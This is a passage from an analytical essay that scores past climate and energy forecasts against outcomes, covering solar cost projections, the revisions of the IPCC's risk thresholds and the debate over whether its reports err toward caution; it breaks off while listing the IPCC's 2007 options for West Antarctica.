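
In *The underestimated potential of solar energy to mitigate climate change* (2017), Felix Creutzig and colleagues showed that models had consistently projected too little solar power. The IPCC's fifth assessment had not treated solar as a strategically important option, although capacity had been growing by almost 40% a year since the late 1990s. Solar grew mainly because its costs fell rapidly and governments adopted policies specifically to support it, and the models represented both factors poorly.

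*Empirically grounded technology forecasts and the energy transition* (Rupert Way and colleagues, 2022) compares 2,905 projections of how fast the cost of solar systems would fall between 2010 and 2020 with what happened. The projections came from the kind of model that the IPCC assesses. They averaged a fall of 2.6% a year, and none exceeded 6%, but the cost actually fell by about 15% a year. A system that cost $100 in 2010 would have cost $77 in 2020 at the average projected rate and at least $54 at the fastest, but it actually cost about $20. Because the projections shared such a large error, they are closer to one failed forecast than to thousands of independent ones.

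The models missed a pattern that engineers have known since the 1930s, when Theodore Wright noticed it in aircraft manufacturing. Each doubling of cumulative production tends to cut the unit cost by a similar percentage, called the learning rate:

Cost = starting cost × (1 − learning rate)ⁿ

Here n is the number of doublings. The learning rate for solar panels has been about 20% over the long run. World solar capacity, a rough stand-in for cumulative production, rose from about 40 gigawatts (GW) in 2010 to about 1,860 GW in 2024, or 5.5 doublings. The formula therefore gives a fall of 71%, since 0.8 to the power of 5.5 is 0.29. According to the International Renewable Energy Agency, the cost of building a large solar plant fell even more, by 87%, from about $5,300 to $700 per kilowatt.

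Cheaper panels also attract more buyers, and the extra production lowers costs further. Many models limited this effect with a cost floor, a price below which solar could not fall, but actual prices repeatedly fell below these floors. Other projections held the amount of solar added each year roughly constant, so projected capacity rose in a straight line while actual capacity doubled every two or three years.

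The formula does not always hold, and it may overstate the effect of experience. Low prices also increase production, so the two would move together even if manufacturers learned nothing from experience. A study of American military production in the Second World War, when demand depended on the war and not on prices, attributed roughly half of the fall in costs to experience and half to the passage of time. Nuclear construction costs rose in several countries as they built more reactors, and modellers had been too optimistic about the technology. Pedersen and colleagues found that the 1992 scenarios projected growth of 2.8% to 4.9% a year in non-fossil energy, while actual growth was 1.7%, and that nuclear power fell short in most scenarios. Forecasters therefore overestimated some clean energy technologies and underestimated others.

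### Scoring one solar projection

The International Energy Agency (IEA), which advises the governments of mostly rich countries, publishes the best-known energy projections. According to The Economist in 2024, the agency projected in 2009 that solar capacity would grow from 23 GW to 244 GW by 2030. The world passed 244 GW in 2016. In 2012 the agency projected just over 600 GW by 2035, and the world reached that level around the end of 2019.

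The 2009 projection can be scored at the end of 2016, when actual capacity was about 295 GW. A straight line from 23 GW in 2009 to 244 GW in 2030 passes through 97 GW in 2016, an error of −198 GW. This is generous to the agency, since steady percentage growth would have given only about 51 GW. Capacity had grown by roughly 38% a year since 2000, and continuing that trend from 2009 would have given about 219 GW, an error of −76 GW. The skill score is:

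1 − 198 ÷ 76 = −1.6

The agency's projection was thus much worse than extending the past trend. By 2024, though, the trend would have overestimated the real total by more than half, at about 2,900 GW. The agency's straight line would have reached only 181 GW, about a tenth of the real total.

The IEA says its long-term scenarios are not forecasts. Its Current Policies Scenario includes only policies already in force, and its Stated Policies Scenario adds those that governments have announced and begun to develop. Neither is meant to predict what governments will decide next. This excuses part of the error, because governments, above all China's, greatly increased their support for solar after 2009. But it doesn't excuse the cost assumptions, because how fast panels get cheaper at a given level of production depends on technology, and a scenario with fixed policies still has to estimate that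 correctly.

The agency also publishes five-year outlooks for renewable energy that it does call forecasts, so they can be judged as forecasts. It raised its forecast of growth by almost 30% in 2022 and by another 33% in 2023, mostly because of solar. Two large upward revisions in a row suggest that it was responding too slowly to new information. In 2025 it cut the forecast by 5%, citing policy changes in the United States and China, so readers can no longer assume that the next revision will be upward.

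## Warnings and risk thresholds: judging what cannot yet be scored

A warning that an ice sheet could collapse at 3 °C of warming may never be scored, because the world may not warm that far or the ice may take a thousand years to respond, whereas a forecast of solar capacity can be scored within a few years. Many of the warnings that matter most to governments, including most of those about AI, are similarly hard to score. Readers can still check whether later reports kept revising a warning in one direction, whether its sources support it, and whether the early stages of the harm have appeared. These checks are weaker than comparing the warning with the outcome, but they can expose a bad warning decades sooner.

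### Revision: the burning embers

Since 2001 the IPCC has summarised climate risks in diagrams called burning embers. Each bar covers one category of risk and shades from white through yellow to red as warming increases. *Burning Embers* (Zommers, Marbaix and colleagues, 2020) traces how the diagrams developed. The first diagrams left out green because it might suggest safety, and the 2014 report added purple for very high risk. The five categories are unique and threatened systems (such as coral reefs), extreme weather, the uneven distribution of impacts, global aggregate impacts, and large-scale singular events such as the collapse of an ice sheet.

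Experts decide where the colours change. In the current definitions, "high" risk means severe and widespread impacts, and "very high" adds irreversible or persistent harm and a limited ability to adapt. The red doesn't start at a fixed number of deaths or dollars, so an observation can't easily prove a threshold wrong. But the thresholds can be compared from one report to the next, as in the revision test.

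Most of the figures below come from the IPCC's 2022 report on impacts. Each is the warming above pre-industrial levels at which a risk rises from moderate to high.

| Category | 2014 report | 2018 report | 2022 report |
|---|---|---|---|
| Unique and threatened systems | about 1.6 °C | 1.5 °C | 0.7–1.2 °C |
| Distribution of impacts | 1.6–2.6 °C | 1.5–2.0 °C | 1.5–2.0 °C |
| Global aggregate impacts | about 3.6 °C | 1.5–2.5 °C | 1.5–2.5 °C |
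| Large-scale singular events | 1.6–3.6 °C | 1.0–2.5 °C | 1.5–2.5 °C |

All four thresholds fell between 2014 and 2018. In 2022 one fell again, two stayed the same and the one for large-scale events rose. *Dataset corresponding to the «Reasons for concern» about climate change impacts* (2023) notes this rise as an exception to the general trend. The Met Office's *Reasons for concern*, an explainer from Britain's weather service, says that all five categories now reach each risk level at lower temperatures than in previous assessments. For high risk, that is true compared with 2014 but not with 2018.

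The threshold for high risk fell furthest for large-scale events. The 2001 report put it at about 5.5 °C. The middle of the range was 2.6 °C in 2014 and 1.75 °C in 2018, and the 2022 report's central estimate was 2.0 °C. A reader who expected the next threshold to be lower would have been right in 2014 but wrong in 2018.

This pattern suggests that the early reports set their thresholds too high and so understated the risk. It is only moderate evidence, because there have been few revisions and the categories overlap. Coral reefs, for instance, count towards both unique systems and large-scale events, so the four falls in 2018 provide perhaps as much evidence as one or two independent ones.

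### Did the evidence, the definitions or the authors change?

All three changed. Zommers and colleagues think new science explains most of the movement, though they say a full explanation would need more analysis. Some of them had helped make the diagrams, so they were partly reviewing their own work.

The evidence on ice sheets did change a great deal. By 2014 researchers had found that ice sheets lost much of their ice during the last warm period between ice ages, when the world was at most 2 °C warmer than in pre-industrial times. Later observations suggested that part of West Antarctica might already be in the early stages of an unstable retreat. The 2022 report was more cautious, calling it "a critical uncertainty" whether such a retreat had begun or was imminent. The new evidence probably explains some of the upward revision that year.

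The definition of a large-scale event also broadened. The early drafts of the 2001 chapter gave the collapse of the West Antarctic ice sheet and the shutdown of an Atlantic current as examples. The 2022 report also counted the loss of coral reefs and the Amazon forest, and drying in the Amazon helped determine the category's threshold for high risk. Adding a sensitive system can lower a category's threshold even without new evidence about ice.

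Risk thresholds also depend on the period considered. The 2022 experts judged ice sheets mainly by how much sea-level rise a given warming would cause over 2,000 years. That rise is 2.3 to 3.1 m if warming peaks at 1.5 °C and 2 to 6 m if it peaks at 2 °C. If they had considered only the next century, they would presumably have set a higher threshold. "High risk at 2 °C" is therefore not a forecast that an ice sheet will collapse by 2100.

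Some changes in definition raised thresholds instead. Since 2014 a risk counts as moderate only if scientists can detect its impacts and attribute them to climate change. Zommers and colleagues think this probably made extreme weather look slightly less risky at low levels of warming than it had in 2007. Thresholds measured from pre-industrial levels also rose when the IPCC raised its estimate of warming before 1986–2005. The 2014 threshold for unique systems was 1 °C above the average for those years, which meant 1.6 °C above pre-industrial levels at the time and would mean 1.7 °C now.

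In one comparison, the average threshold for high risk fell most between the 2001 and 2007 assessments, by almost half. That drop coincided with an almost complete change of authors, as only two of the 19 people who wrote the relevant 2007 chapter had worked on its 2001 predecessor. The new diagram appeared in neither the chapter nor the summary of the 2007 report, and its authors published it in a journal in 2009.

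For years IPCC authors settled thresholds in meetings and kept no systematic record of their reasons. Marbaix, Magnan and colleagues (2025), in *Climate change risks illustrated by the Intergovernmental Panel on Climate Change*, collected every ember into one database and found that the reasons for some thresholds may be impossible to recover from the published reports. The 2022 process was better. Experts first gave their thresholds independently, then saw an anonymous summary of the group's answers, and then met to agree on a figure. The IPCC describes the methods as identical to those of 2014, with a more structured approach added. But people may answer differently when they commit to a number in private before a group discussion, so the new procedure could by itself have moved some thresholds.

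The next panel could separate these causes with little extra work by rating the old evidence alone and then all the evidence together. Suppose the last report put a threshold at 3.0 °C, and the new panel puts it at 2.6 °C from the old evidence and 2.0 °C from all the evidence. New evidence then accounts for 0.6 °C of the fall, and different judges, definitions or procedures account for the other 0.4 °C.

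### Tipping points: "likely" then, "could" now

In *Climate tipping points*, Lenton, Rockström and colleagues (2019) write that the IPCC once considered large-scale events likely only above 5 °C of warming, and that its 2018 and 2019 reports suggest they could happen between 1 and 2 °C. This well-known comparison mixes two kinds of statement, since the first is about when the events are likely and the second is about when they are possible. The IPCC's vocabulary had also changed. According to Carbon Brief's *Nine tipping points that could be triggered by climate change*, the 2001 report discussed "large-scale discontinuities", and the 2007 report was the first to use "tipping point".

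An event with a 10% chance at 1.5 °C and a 70% chance at 5 °C would fit both statements, even if the IPCC had not revised its judgement. The embers show that its judgement did shift, but comparing "likely" with "could" makes the shift look larger than it was.

Lenton and colleagues argue that a serious risk assessment must consider tipping points, however limited our understanding is, because the damage would be huge and irreversible, so even a small probability may justify action. This is a good reason to plan for tipping points, but it isn't evidence that they are probable. The same article cites a 10–35% chance that the Arctic becomes largely ice-free in summer at 2 °C, a claim that someone could eventually score.

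### Audit: the Himalayan glaciers

An audit checks whether the evidence supports a statement, so it can be done before the outcome is known. The claim in the IPCC's 2007 report that Himalayan glaciers could disappear by 2035 would easily have failed an audit. Its source was a 2005 report by the conservation group WWF that no journal had peer-reviewed.

In 2010 the InterAcademy Council used the review comments to reconstruct how the claim survived. Six experts reviewed the section in the first draft and none criticised it. The second draft did draw criticism. The authors wrote "Missed to clarify this one" beside the comment about the two incompatible forecasts. Hayley Fowler of Newcastle University doubted that the claim held for the large glaciers of the Karakoram, where measurements suggested growth, and supplied references. The authors noted that they could not get hold of them and would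 consider them for the final version. A member of the IPCC's support staff pointed out that the section had only one reference.

India's government also objected, calling the conclusion "very drastic" in its comments on the Summary for Policymakers and asking for it to be either supported with a reference or deleted. The authors removed the material from the summary but left the claim in the chapter.

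The authors and review editors didn't act on what the reviewers told them. The number of comments was probably part of the problem, since the 2007 volume on impacts drew about 37,000 over two drafts. The council recommended that review editors pick out the most important objections and that authors answer those in detail. It also cited an analysis of the 2001 assessment, which found that journal articles made up 84% of the references in the physical science volume but only 59% in the impacts volume. Claims about impacts are therefore more likely to depend on sources that nobody outside the publishing organisation has checked.

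To find out how many other mistakes there are besides a notorious one, someone has to check a whole set of statements, including those nobody has complained about. The Netherlands Environmental Assessment Agency (PBL) did this for the report's regional chapters at the Dutch government's request. PBL found no errors that would undermine the main conclusions, though it wanted clearer foundations for some summary statements. The IPCC (2010) announced that the review had confirmed its core conclusions. That is fair if "confirmed" means that the evidence of the time supported them. PBL did not test whether the projected impacts would happen.

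PBL's *Assessing an IPCC assessment* (2010) also found that the summaries tended to single out the most important negative impacts, an approach governments had agreed to beforehand. A summary can mislead this way even if every sentence in it is true. Suppose a chapter projects that crop yields will fall by 20% in three regions and rise by 5% in seven others of equal size. A summary that mentions only the three is accurate, but a reader may expect a severe global loss when the average change is −2.5%.

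There is a decent case for concentrating on dangers, because a minister needs to know what to prepare for more than what will go well. But it can mislead readers who treat the list of dangers as a balanced forecast. PBL advised the IPCC to add the full range of effects and an analysis of worst cases. The first addition would probably make a summary less gloomy and the second would make it more so, which suggests the agency was not simply asking for a milder report.

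### Early indicators: coral reefs and extinctions

Harms often develop in stages, and the early stages can be checked decades before the final one. Unusually warm water causes coral bleaching, in which corals lose the algae that feed them. Many die if the heat lasts. A reef can recover, but not if bleaching keeps returning too soon. The IPCC's 2018 report projected with very high confidence that reefs would decline by a further 70–90% at 1.5 °C of warming.

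The first stages have clearly happened. The 2022 report dates the first detected impacts on reefs to the 1980s, at about 0.4 °C of warming. In the Indian Ocean it lists mass bleaching in 1998, 2010, 2015 and 2016, so the gaps shrank from twelve years to one. In 2015 and 2016, half the coral on shallow reefs in the northern and central two-thirds of the Great Barrier Reef died. In 2018, the number of new corals settling there was 11% of the long-term average.

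The last stage is less certain. Coral cover in the northern and central parts of the Great Barrier Reef recovered to record levels by 2022, largely because of fast-growing species, before more bleaching in 2024 reduced it again. Deaths in one hot year are therefore a poor measure of permanent loss. Warming is now close enough to 1.5 °C for the 2018 projection to be tested soon, but it doesn't specify how quickly the decline should follow or whether it refers to living coral or to whole reefs. Someone should settle both points before the results are in.

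Early indicators also need checking. Lenton and colleagues write that half the shallow-water corals on the Great Barrier Reef were lost, but omit that this figure applies only to the reef's northern and central two-thirds. If coral were spread evenly and the southern third lost none, the loss across the whole reef would be a third.

There is much less evidence on extinction. In its 2007 report, the IPCC warned that about 20–30% of the species studied would probably face a higher risk of extinction if warming exceeded 1.5 to 2.5 °C. By 2022 it could name the first extinctions attributed to climate change, including the golden toad and the Bramble Cay melomys, a small Australian rodent. These cases show that the danger is real, but they are too few to establish whether the share of species at risk is 3% or 30%, and a species at higher risk can still survive.

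Local extinctions, where a species vanishes from some of the places it lives, might be a better indicator because they come earlier and are more common. Román-Palacios and Wiens (2020), whom the IPCC cites, linked them to extreme temperatures in up to 44% of species. But the range around that figure was 0–75%, which is too wide to test much.

The IPCC's "burning embers" diagrams allow one more partial check. In 2014 the IPCC put high risk for unique systems at 1.6 °C of warming. Its 2022 report judged that a substantial number of these systems were already at high risk by 2000–2010, at about 0.85 °C. If the later judgement is right, the danger that the 2014 report placed in the future had already arrived. The IPCC is judging its own work on a loosely defined scale, but the gap is large and the later judgement draws on observed damage.

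### Harms that policy may have averted

Many warnings describe what will happen if people carry on as before. If governments change policy and the harm doesn't occur, the warning has not failed, because its condition was never met. The embers in the 2022 report assume little or no adaptation beyond existing practices. In one study behind them, the risk of heat-related deaths becomes high at 1.5 °C with little adaptation, but only at 1.8 °C with more adaptation. If a country installs heat alerts and has few heat-related deaths at 1.6 °C, that does not disprove the warning.

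However, anyone who raises a false alarm can make the same excuse. The claim is really a subtraction:

Harm averted = harm expected without the policy − harm observed

Nobody can observe the harm that would have occurred without the policy, and estimates of it usually come from the same model that produced the warning. Using such an estimate to defend the warning is circular unless there is independent evidence for the model. Someone defending the warning should show that the policy reduced the cause of the harm, that the harm then eased when and where the theory implies, and that nothing else explains the improvement.

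The ozone warnings pass this test because of the independent evidence for the chemistry and the pattern of the recovery. The defence of RCP8.5 is much weaker, because slower income growth is another possible explanation.

Deaths from extreme weather are a harder case. Formetta and Feyen (2019), also cited in the IPCC's 2022 report, found that mortality and economic losses had declined worldwide over four decades, especially in low-income countries. The IPCC nevertheless judged in the same report that the risk from extreme weather was becoming high. Both can be true if people became less vulnerable faster than the weather became more dangerous. Early-warning systems and flood defences probably saved many lives, but so did rising incomes and better housing, which people would have wanted without any climate warning. Crediting policy would require evidence such as deaths falling faster in places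 that introduced warning systems than in similar places that didn't.

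## Do the errors lean towards caution?

The forecasts examined so far have erred in both directions. The 1990 report projected too much warming and the 2001 report too little sea-level rise, while energy models overestimated coal and underestimated solar power. Critics who accuse the IPCC of exaggerating can therefore cite real errors, and so can the many scientists who call its reports "conservative". If the reports consistently understate harm, a minister should plan for somewhat more harm than the next report projects.

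### Four meanings of "conservative"

People call an assessment "cautious" for at least four faults. Its central estimates of harm may be too low. Its ranges may be too narrow, so that outcomes worse than the range happen too often. It may leave out a harmful process, as the 2007 sea-level range left out faster ice flow. Or its wording may be too weak, for instance if nearly everything described as "likely" happens.

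Leaving out a harmful process usually lowers the central estimate and cuts off the top of the range, so those three faults often occur together. Weak wording can occur alone, because an author can calculate a number correctly and then describe it too timidly. Evidence for one fault doesn't establish another, so a count of timid words can't show that the sea-level projections were too low.

### The least-drama hypothesis

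*Climate change prediction* (Brysse, Oreskes and colleagues, 2013) makes the best-known argument that the reports are too cautious. It argues that scientists tend towards less alarming predictions, which it calls "erring on the side of least drama". It attributes this to values such as restraint and objectivity, which lead scientists to demand more evidence for a dramatic conclusion than for an undramatic one. It doesn't accuse anyone of doing this on purpose.

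Most of their evidence comes from other people's comparisons of IPCC projections with later observations. One is the 2007 paper by Rahmstorf and colleagues on sea level, which also found temperature in the upper part of the 2001 report's range. Another is a 2009 US National Research Council report, which said that IPCC projections "may have been too conservative" on emissions, surface temperature and sea level. Also in 2009, an international group reviewed research since the 2007 assessment in *The Copenhagen Diagnosis*. It found warming in line with the models, but faster change than expected in sea level, Arctic sea ice, ice sheets, rainfall in wet regions and emissions.

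Brysse and colleagues also point out that no IPCC projection had yet included the gases that frozen ground would release as it thawed. This ground holds about 1,672 billion tonnes of carbon, more than twice as much as the atmosphere.

They also interviewed scientists. Jonathan Shanklin, one of the discoverers of the ozone hole, thought that scientists' best guesses for many climate scenarios had been worse than the figures in the IPCC's report. Neil Harris, an ozone chemist who contributed to the 1995 and 2001 assessments, said that every report had underemphasised the more extreme possibilities. This is direct evidence that authors held back, which comparing numbers can't provide. But it rests on two people's recollections, and authors who thought the reports too alarming might have been less inclined to say so to researchers studying understatement.

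### How independent are the studies?

The collected studies provide less evidence than their number suggests. Brysse and colleagues acknowledge that *The Copenhagen Diagnosis* used much of the same data as the 2007 paper, but they find it noteworthy that "an independent analysis by a different group" agreed. The groups overlapped, however, since Stefan Rahmstorf was an author of both publications. The variables are also related, because a warmer ocean expands and melts ice from below. Faster-than-expected ocean warming, ice loss and sea-level rise are therefore only partly independent evidence of caution.

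The choice of variables is also a problem, because Brysse and colleagues could use only projections that somebody had already checked, which they admit are a small part of the total. Researchers have more reason to publish a check when a projection has gone badly wrong. Some of the remaining evidence doesn't concern forecast errors. For example, one study they cite judged that words such as "catastrophic" and "urgent" in climate research were reasonable descriptions of the science. Brysse and colleagues also found the IPCC's claims about hurricanes somewhat more forceful than those of a later expert group, which is, if anything, mild evidence against their hypothesis.

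The timing of the comparisons matters most, because they date from 2007 to 2011, when emissions had been growing unusually fast and Arctic sea ice had just fallen to a record low. Emissions growth has since slowed, and September sea ice has shown no significant decline since 2005. *The Copenhagen Diagnosis* put sea-level rise at 3.4 mm a year, about 80% above past projections. With the corrected satellite figure of about 3 mm, the excess is nearer 60%. That is still a large underestimate, so sea level remains evidence of caution, but anyone repeating all the comparisons today would find a weaker pattern.

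### Does new research usually bring worse news?

Freudenburg and Muselli (2010), in *Global warming estimates, media expectations, and the asymmetry of scientific challenge*, reasoned that industry-funded critics attack alarming findings much harder than reassuring ones, so reassuring findings get less scrutiny and the consensus drifts towards them. If so, new research should mostly show that things are worse than the consensus had assumed. Checking whether it does is close to the revision test.

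They looked for new findings in four American newspapers (the New York Times, Washington Post, Los Angeles Times and Wall Street Journal). Earlier research had shown that these papers made climate science look more disputed than it was, so Freudenburg and Muselli expected them to over-report findings that challenged the consensus. They took articles from the two hottest and two coldest months of 1998–2002 and 2008:

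| Subject of the article | Worse than expected | As expected | Better than expected |
|---|---|---|---|
| Observed climate change | 31 | 6 | 3 |
| Its implications | 86 | 9 | 2 |
| Total | 117 | 15 | 5 |

Bad surprises outnumbered good ones by 23 to 1. Freudenburg and Muselli point out that journals and newspapers prefer surprising results, which helps explain why only 15 articles reported that things were as expected. The excess of bad surprises over good ones would need another explanation, such as a preference for bad news.

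The choice of newspapers also protects the result less than it seems to. The newspapers had exaggerated the dispute mainly by covering climate as a political story and quoting think tanks. But Freudenburg and Muselli explain that other journalists, with more scientific training, usually write the articles about new research, so the bias may not apply to the articles they counted.

If good and bad surprises were equally common, editors would have had to be 23 times as likely to print the bad ones to produce this result. It seems more plausible that new findings did lean towards bad news, but by much less than 23 to 1. Freudenburg and Muselli didn't check whether later research upheld the findings, and some alarming first results shrink when others repeat the work. In *The Asymmetric War on Climate Change*, gpwayne (2010) quotes them calling it "premature" to treat their results as definitive.

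### Is the wording too weak?

Herrando-Pérez, Bradshaw and colleagues (2019), in *Statistical Language Backs Conservatism in Climate-Change Assessments*, counted 3,191 calibrated terms in the IPCC's 2013 report on the physical science, of which 1,979 expressed confidence and 1,212 likelihood. In the Summary for Policymakers, 59% of the confidence terms were medium or lower, and 58% of the likelihood terms were "likely" or "unlikely". The strongest terms, such as "virtually certain" and "very high confidence", made up at most 8% of the terms in any part of the report. Herrando-Pérez and colleagues call this tone "remarkably conservative" and contrast it with scientists' overwhelming agreement that people are warming the planet.

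The comparison is unfair because scientists can agree that people cause warming and still be unsure how rainfall will change over one ocean, and the report contains many more statements of the uncertain kind. The count also leaves out the most confident sentences, since the IPCC lets authors state the best-established findings as plain facts, without a calibrated term. Herrando-Pérez and colleagues discuss both points, and add that authors often report a "likely range" by convention. An author who follows that convention is choosing how wide a range to report and isn't necessarily being timid.

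To show that the wording is too weak, someone would have to check how often the things called "likely" happened, as Mandel and Barnes did with intelligence forecasts. The authors were underconfident if 95% of them happened, but "likely" was the right word if 75% did. The 2019 count can't distinguish between these cases, though it suggests that readers may take "likely" to mean 66% when the authors had a much higher probability in mind.

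### Errors in the other direction

Temperature projections have the longest record of checks, and their errors don't lean consistently in either direction. Of the 17 projections that Hausfather and colleagues scored, four predicted too much warming and three predicted too little.

Roger Pielke Jr. reached a similar verdict in *Climate predictions and observations* (2008), a letter to *Nature Geoscience* that compared several IPCC reports. According to its conclusion, which he quotes in *Real Climate on My Letter to Nature Geosciences* (2008), observed temperatures were at the low end of the 1990 report's range and the high end of the 2001 report's. The 1990 report also overstated sea-level rise, while the 2001 report understated it.

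Brysse and colleagues cite this letter as support, but they have to set aside the 1990 report to do so. They write, accurately, that "the most recent three assessments" show either no bias or underestimation. If the 1990 report is included, there are errors in both directions.

Rahmstorf objected to the letter in a RealClimate blog post, *Model-data-comparison, Lesson 2* (Stefan, 2008). He pointed out that Pielke had drawn a single line for each report without its uncertainty range, and that the 1990 projection included greenhouse gases but not aerosols, so its assumptions did not match real conditions. Pielke replied that adding the ranges would not change his conclusion and that he had made no claim about the causes of warming. Both objections are sound if the aim is to test the models, but they matter less for a minister who had to use the projection as published.

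How accurate the temperature projections look has also depended on when they were scored. In late 2012, Rahmstorf and two colleagues removed the effects of El Niño, volcanoes and solar variation from the temperature record and found that warming matched the 2001 and 2007 projections, as Skeptical Science reported. Less than a year later, *Global Temperature Trends and IPCC* (Pielke 2013) used unadjusted data to 2012 and found that all four reports had projected too much warming. Observed warming since 1990 was 47% of the rate projected in 1990, 91% of the 1995 rate and 80% of the rates in the 2001 and 2007 reports. Record warmth has since closed the gap between observations and the 2007 and 2013 generations of models, and the usual criticism of the newest generation is that some of its models project too much warming.

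The 47% is probably too low. In *Verification of IPCC Temperature Forecasts 1990, 1995, 2001, and 2007*, an earlier version of the exercise from January 2008, Pielke read the first projection as 0.6 °C of warming by 2007. The climate scientist Gavin Schmidt objected that this was far too high, and Pielke agreed it might be about 0.45 °C. If he used the same line in 2013, the correction would raise 47% to about 63%, and the projection would still be much too warm.

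In the same post, Pielke noted that each new report had moved its projection closer to temperatures already measured, partly because the projections started in 1990, years before the later reports came out. He suspected after-the-fact curve fitting. Cook (2008) disagreed, arguing that the 2001 projections were essentially independent of temperatures since 1990 because the models rest on physics. Pielke proposed a test: if temperatures fell below the 2007 projection, the next report would project less warming. Temperatures did fall below it, and the 2013 report lowered its near-term range, citing the slowdown. One successful prediction doesn't prove much, but if authors do follow recent data, their projections will look too cautious after a decade of fast warming and too alarming after a slow one. A reader who checks only one decade could mistake this for a permanent bias.

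Emissions are a clearer case of overstatement. Brysse and colleagues counted them as another underestimate because emissions were then tracking the highest scenarios. Emissions have since grown more slowly than in most baseline scenarios. According to Pielke's *How to Understand the New IPCC Report*, the IPCC rated the likelihood of its highest-emission scenarios as low in its 2021 report. Scenarios aren't forecasts, so they are awkward evidence of bias in either direction, but anyone who counted them as underestimates in 2009 should be willing to count them as overestimates now.

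### Summaries that lean towards the severe end

In *Divergence in Climate Change Communication*, Galiani, Mettola La Giglia and Sosa (2026) compared the IPCC's Technical Summaries with its Summaries for Policymakers, and the Summaries for Policymakers with coverage in ten American and British newspapers. They matched about 114,000 pairs of claims covering all six assessments, then used language models to score whether the later text in each pair leaned towards the more severe or the milder end of the earlier one.

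Both steps moved towards the severe end of the IPCC's ranges but stayed within them. Most of the shift came from stressing the larger numbers within a range, less from dropping expressions of uncertainty, and almost none from picking the worst emissions scenarios.

Pielke's *Does the IPCC Exaggerate Climate Science?* reports the scores on a scale from −2 to +2. The IPCC's summaries scored between 4% and 13% of the maximum upward shift, depending on the assessment, and newspapers added 5% to 9%. A score of 13% is an average of 0.26 points, as if 26 of every 100 pairs had moved up one point and the rest had not moved. Three language models from different companies agreed on the direction, though they may share a bias. The lean is fairly small, but it is the opposite of what many people expect from a text that governments approve line by line.

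Pielke concludes that the study by Galiani and colleagues "comprehensively refutes" the claim that climate scientists purposely underplay their findings. Brysse and colleagues never claimed that scientists do this on purpose. More importantly, the study compares texts with each other, so it doesn't test the least-drama hypothesis, which is about how texts compare with outcomes.

Suppose a technical summary projects 20 to 60 cm of sea-level rise, the policymakers' summary stresses the 60, and the sea then rises by 80. The policymakers' summary leaned towards the severe end and was still 20 cm too low. Something like this may have happened in 2007. The shift towards severity was largest in that year's assessment, but its sea-level range left out faster ice flow, and stressing the higher numbers in the range could not make up for that omission.

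The study is evidence against one version of the complaint, that governments and lead authors routinely water down the technical findings when they write the summary. If they did, the scores should have been negative. Any watering down must happen earlier, when authors choose what to model and which studies to trust.

### The revision test on sea level and climate sensitivity

If the reports had understated harm, their estimates should have risen gradually as evidence accumulated. Projected warming is a poor test of this because the assumed emissions kept changing. The 1995 report cut the best estimate of warming for 2100 by about a third, to 2 °C, mainly because it assumed lower emissions, added the cooling effect of aerosols and improved its treatment of the carbon cycle. Climate sensitivity, the eventual warming from a doubling of carbon dioxide, is a better test because it doesn't depend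 on emissions scenarios. Sea level is a less reliable test than climate sensitivity, but it matters more to planners.

| IPCC report | Sea-level rise by about 2100 (m) | Middle of range (m) | Climate sensitivity (°C) | Best estimate (°C) |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1990 | 0.31–1.1 | 0.71 | 1.5–4.5 | 2.5 |
| 1995 | 0.13–0.94 | 0.54 | 1.5–4.5 | 2.5 |
| 2001 | 0.09–0.88 | 0.49 | 1.5–4.5 | none |
| 2007 | 0.18–0.59 | 0.39 | 2.0–4.5 | 3.0 |
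| 2013 | 0.26–0.82 | 0.54 | 1.5–4.5 | none |
| 2021 | 0.28–1.01 | 0.65 | 2.5–4.0 | 3.0 |

The middle of the sea-level range fell three times and then rose twice. Three of the four later revisions repeated the direction of the one before. This is only weak evidence of slow adjustment, because independent revisions would produce at least three repeats about 31% of the time. The range did not climb steadily, and the latest one is slightly lower than the first.

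Much of the recent rise in the projections also comes from changes in what they covered. The 2007 range excluded faster ice flow, and the 2013 report's 0.82 m is an average for 2081–2100. For 2100, that report's highest scenario gave up to 0.98 m, almost the same as the 1.01 m in 2021. Apart from the 2007 range, the reports don't show a persistent lean. But if Antarctic ice cliffs collapse this century, the likely ranges in all six reports will have been too low.

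Estimates of climate sensitivity pass the test more easily. The lower bound of the range rose, fell and rose again, so earlier changes did not predict later ones. The upper bound never rose, and it fell in 2021. The best estimate did increase, from 2.5 to 3 °C, which is consistent with the finding that the 1990 report's model produced slightly too little warming for a given forcing.

The range for climate sensitivity hardly moved for two decades, and Brysse and colleagues suggest that scientists may become anchored to a familiar figure. But anchoring would slow changes in both directions. Brysse and colleagues also complain that the 2007 report made little use of a 2005 modelling experiment that gave a nearly 5% chance of a sensitivity above 8 °C. That caution looks justified, because the 2021 report put the very likely range at 2 to 5 °C.

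The errors lean towards caution mainly for variables where scientists left out or poorly understood a physical process. They lean the other way for emissions and clean energy.

| Variable | Direction of error | Likely cause |
|---|---|---|
| Global temperature | No consistent direction | Wrong forcing, above all in 1990, and natural variation |
| Sea level | Harm overstated in 1990, understated in 2001 | Too much forcing in 1990; too little ocean expansion and ice loss later |
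| Arctic summer sea ice | Harm understated | Too little ice loss per degree of warming, with natural variation widening the early gap |
| Ozone loss before 1985 | Harm understated | Missing reactions on cloud particles |
| CO₂ emissions since 2005 | Harm overstated | Too much income growth |
| Solar power | Cost overstated, growth understated | Slow assumed learning and cost floors |
| Risk thresholds | Harm probably understated in early reports | New evidence, though definitions and authors also changed |

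## How writing by consensus can bias a report

An error in a report is evidence of a flawed writing process only if a more accurate answer was available at the time. If every expert privately expected 40 cm of sea-level rise, the report projected 40 cm and the sea rose by 60 cm, then the science was wrong and the writing process did no harm. But if most of the experts expected 60 cm, or published research pointed to that figure, something in the process lowered the projection. Telling these cases apart requires knowing what the authors thought or what research they could have read, which a comparison of forecasts with outcomes doesn't show.

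The ozone hole is a borderline case. The models did not include reactions on cloud particles. According to a long extract in Grist from *The Limits of Consensus* (Oppenheimer, O'Neill and colleagues, 2007), most researchers had discounted such reactions years before, but some scientists were concerned about them, and the assessments generally played the problem down. Those scientists didn't know enough to forecast a hole, but they knew enough for an assessment to warn that its ranges covered only reactions between gases.

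### The 2007 decision on West Antarctica

The best-documented case is the IPCC's treatment of the West Antarctic ice sheet in 2007. The ice sheet contains enough ice to raise the sea by about 5 m. Most of it rests on ground below sea level, and floating ice shelves at its edges slow its flow into the sea. In early 2002 a large section of the Larsen B ice shelf, on the nearby Antarctic Peninsula, broke up within five weeks, and the glaciers behind it sped up. The ice-sheet models of the time could not reproduce the break-up or the acceleration.

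The 2001 report had judged West Antarctica stable until 2100 and given a highly uncertain upper limit for how fast it might lose ice after that. The new observations undermined that judgement while the next report was being written. Brysse and colleagues list four options that its authors had:

1. Use the existing models and add warnings about their faults.
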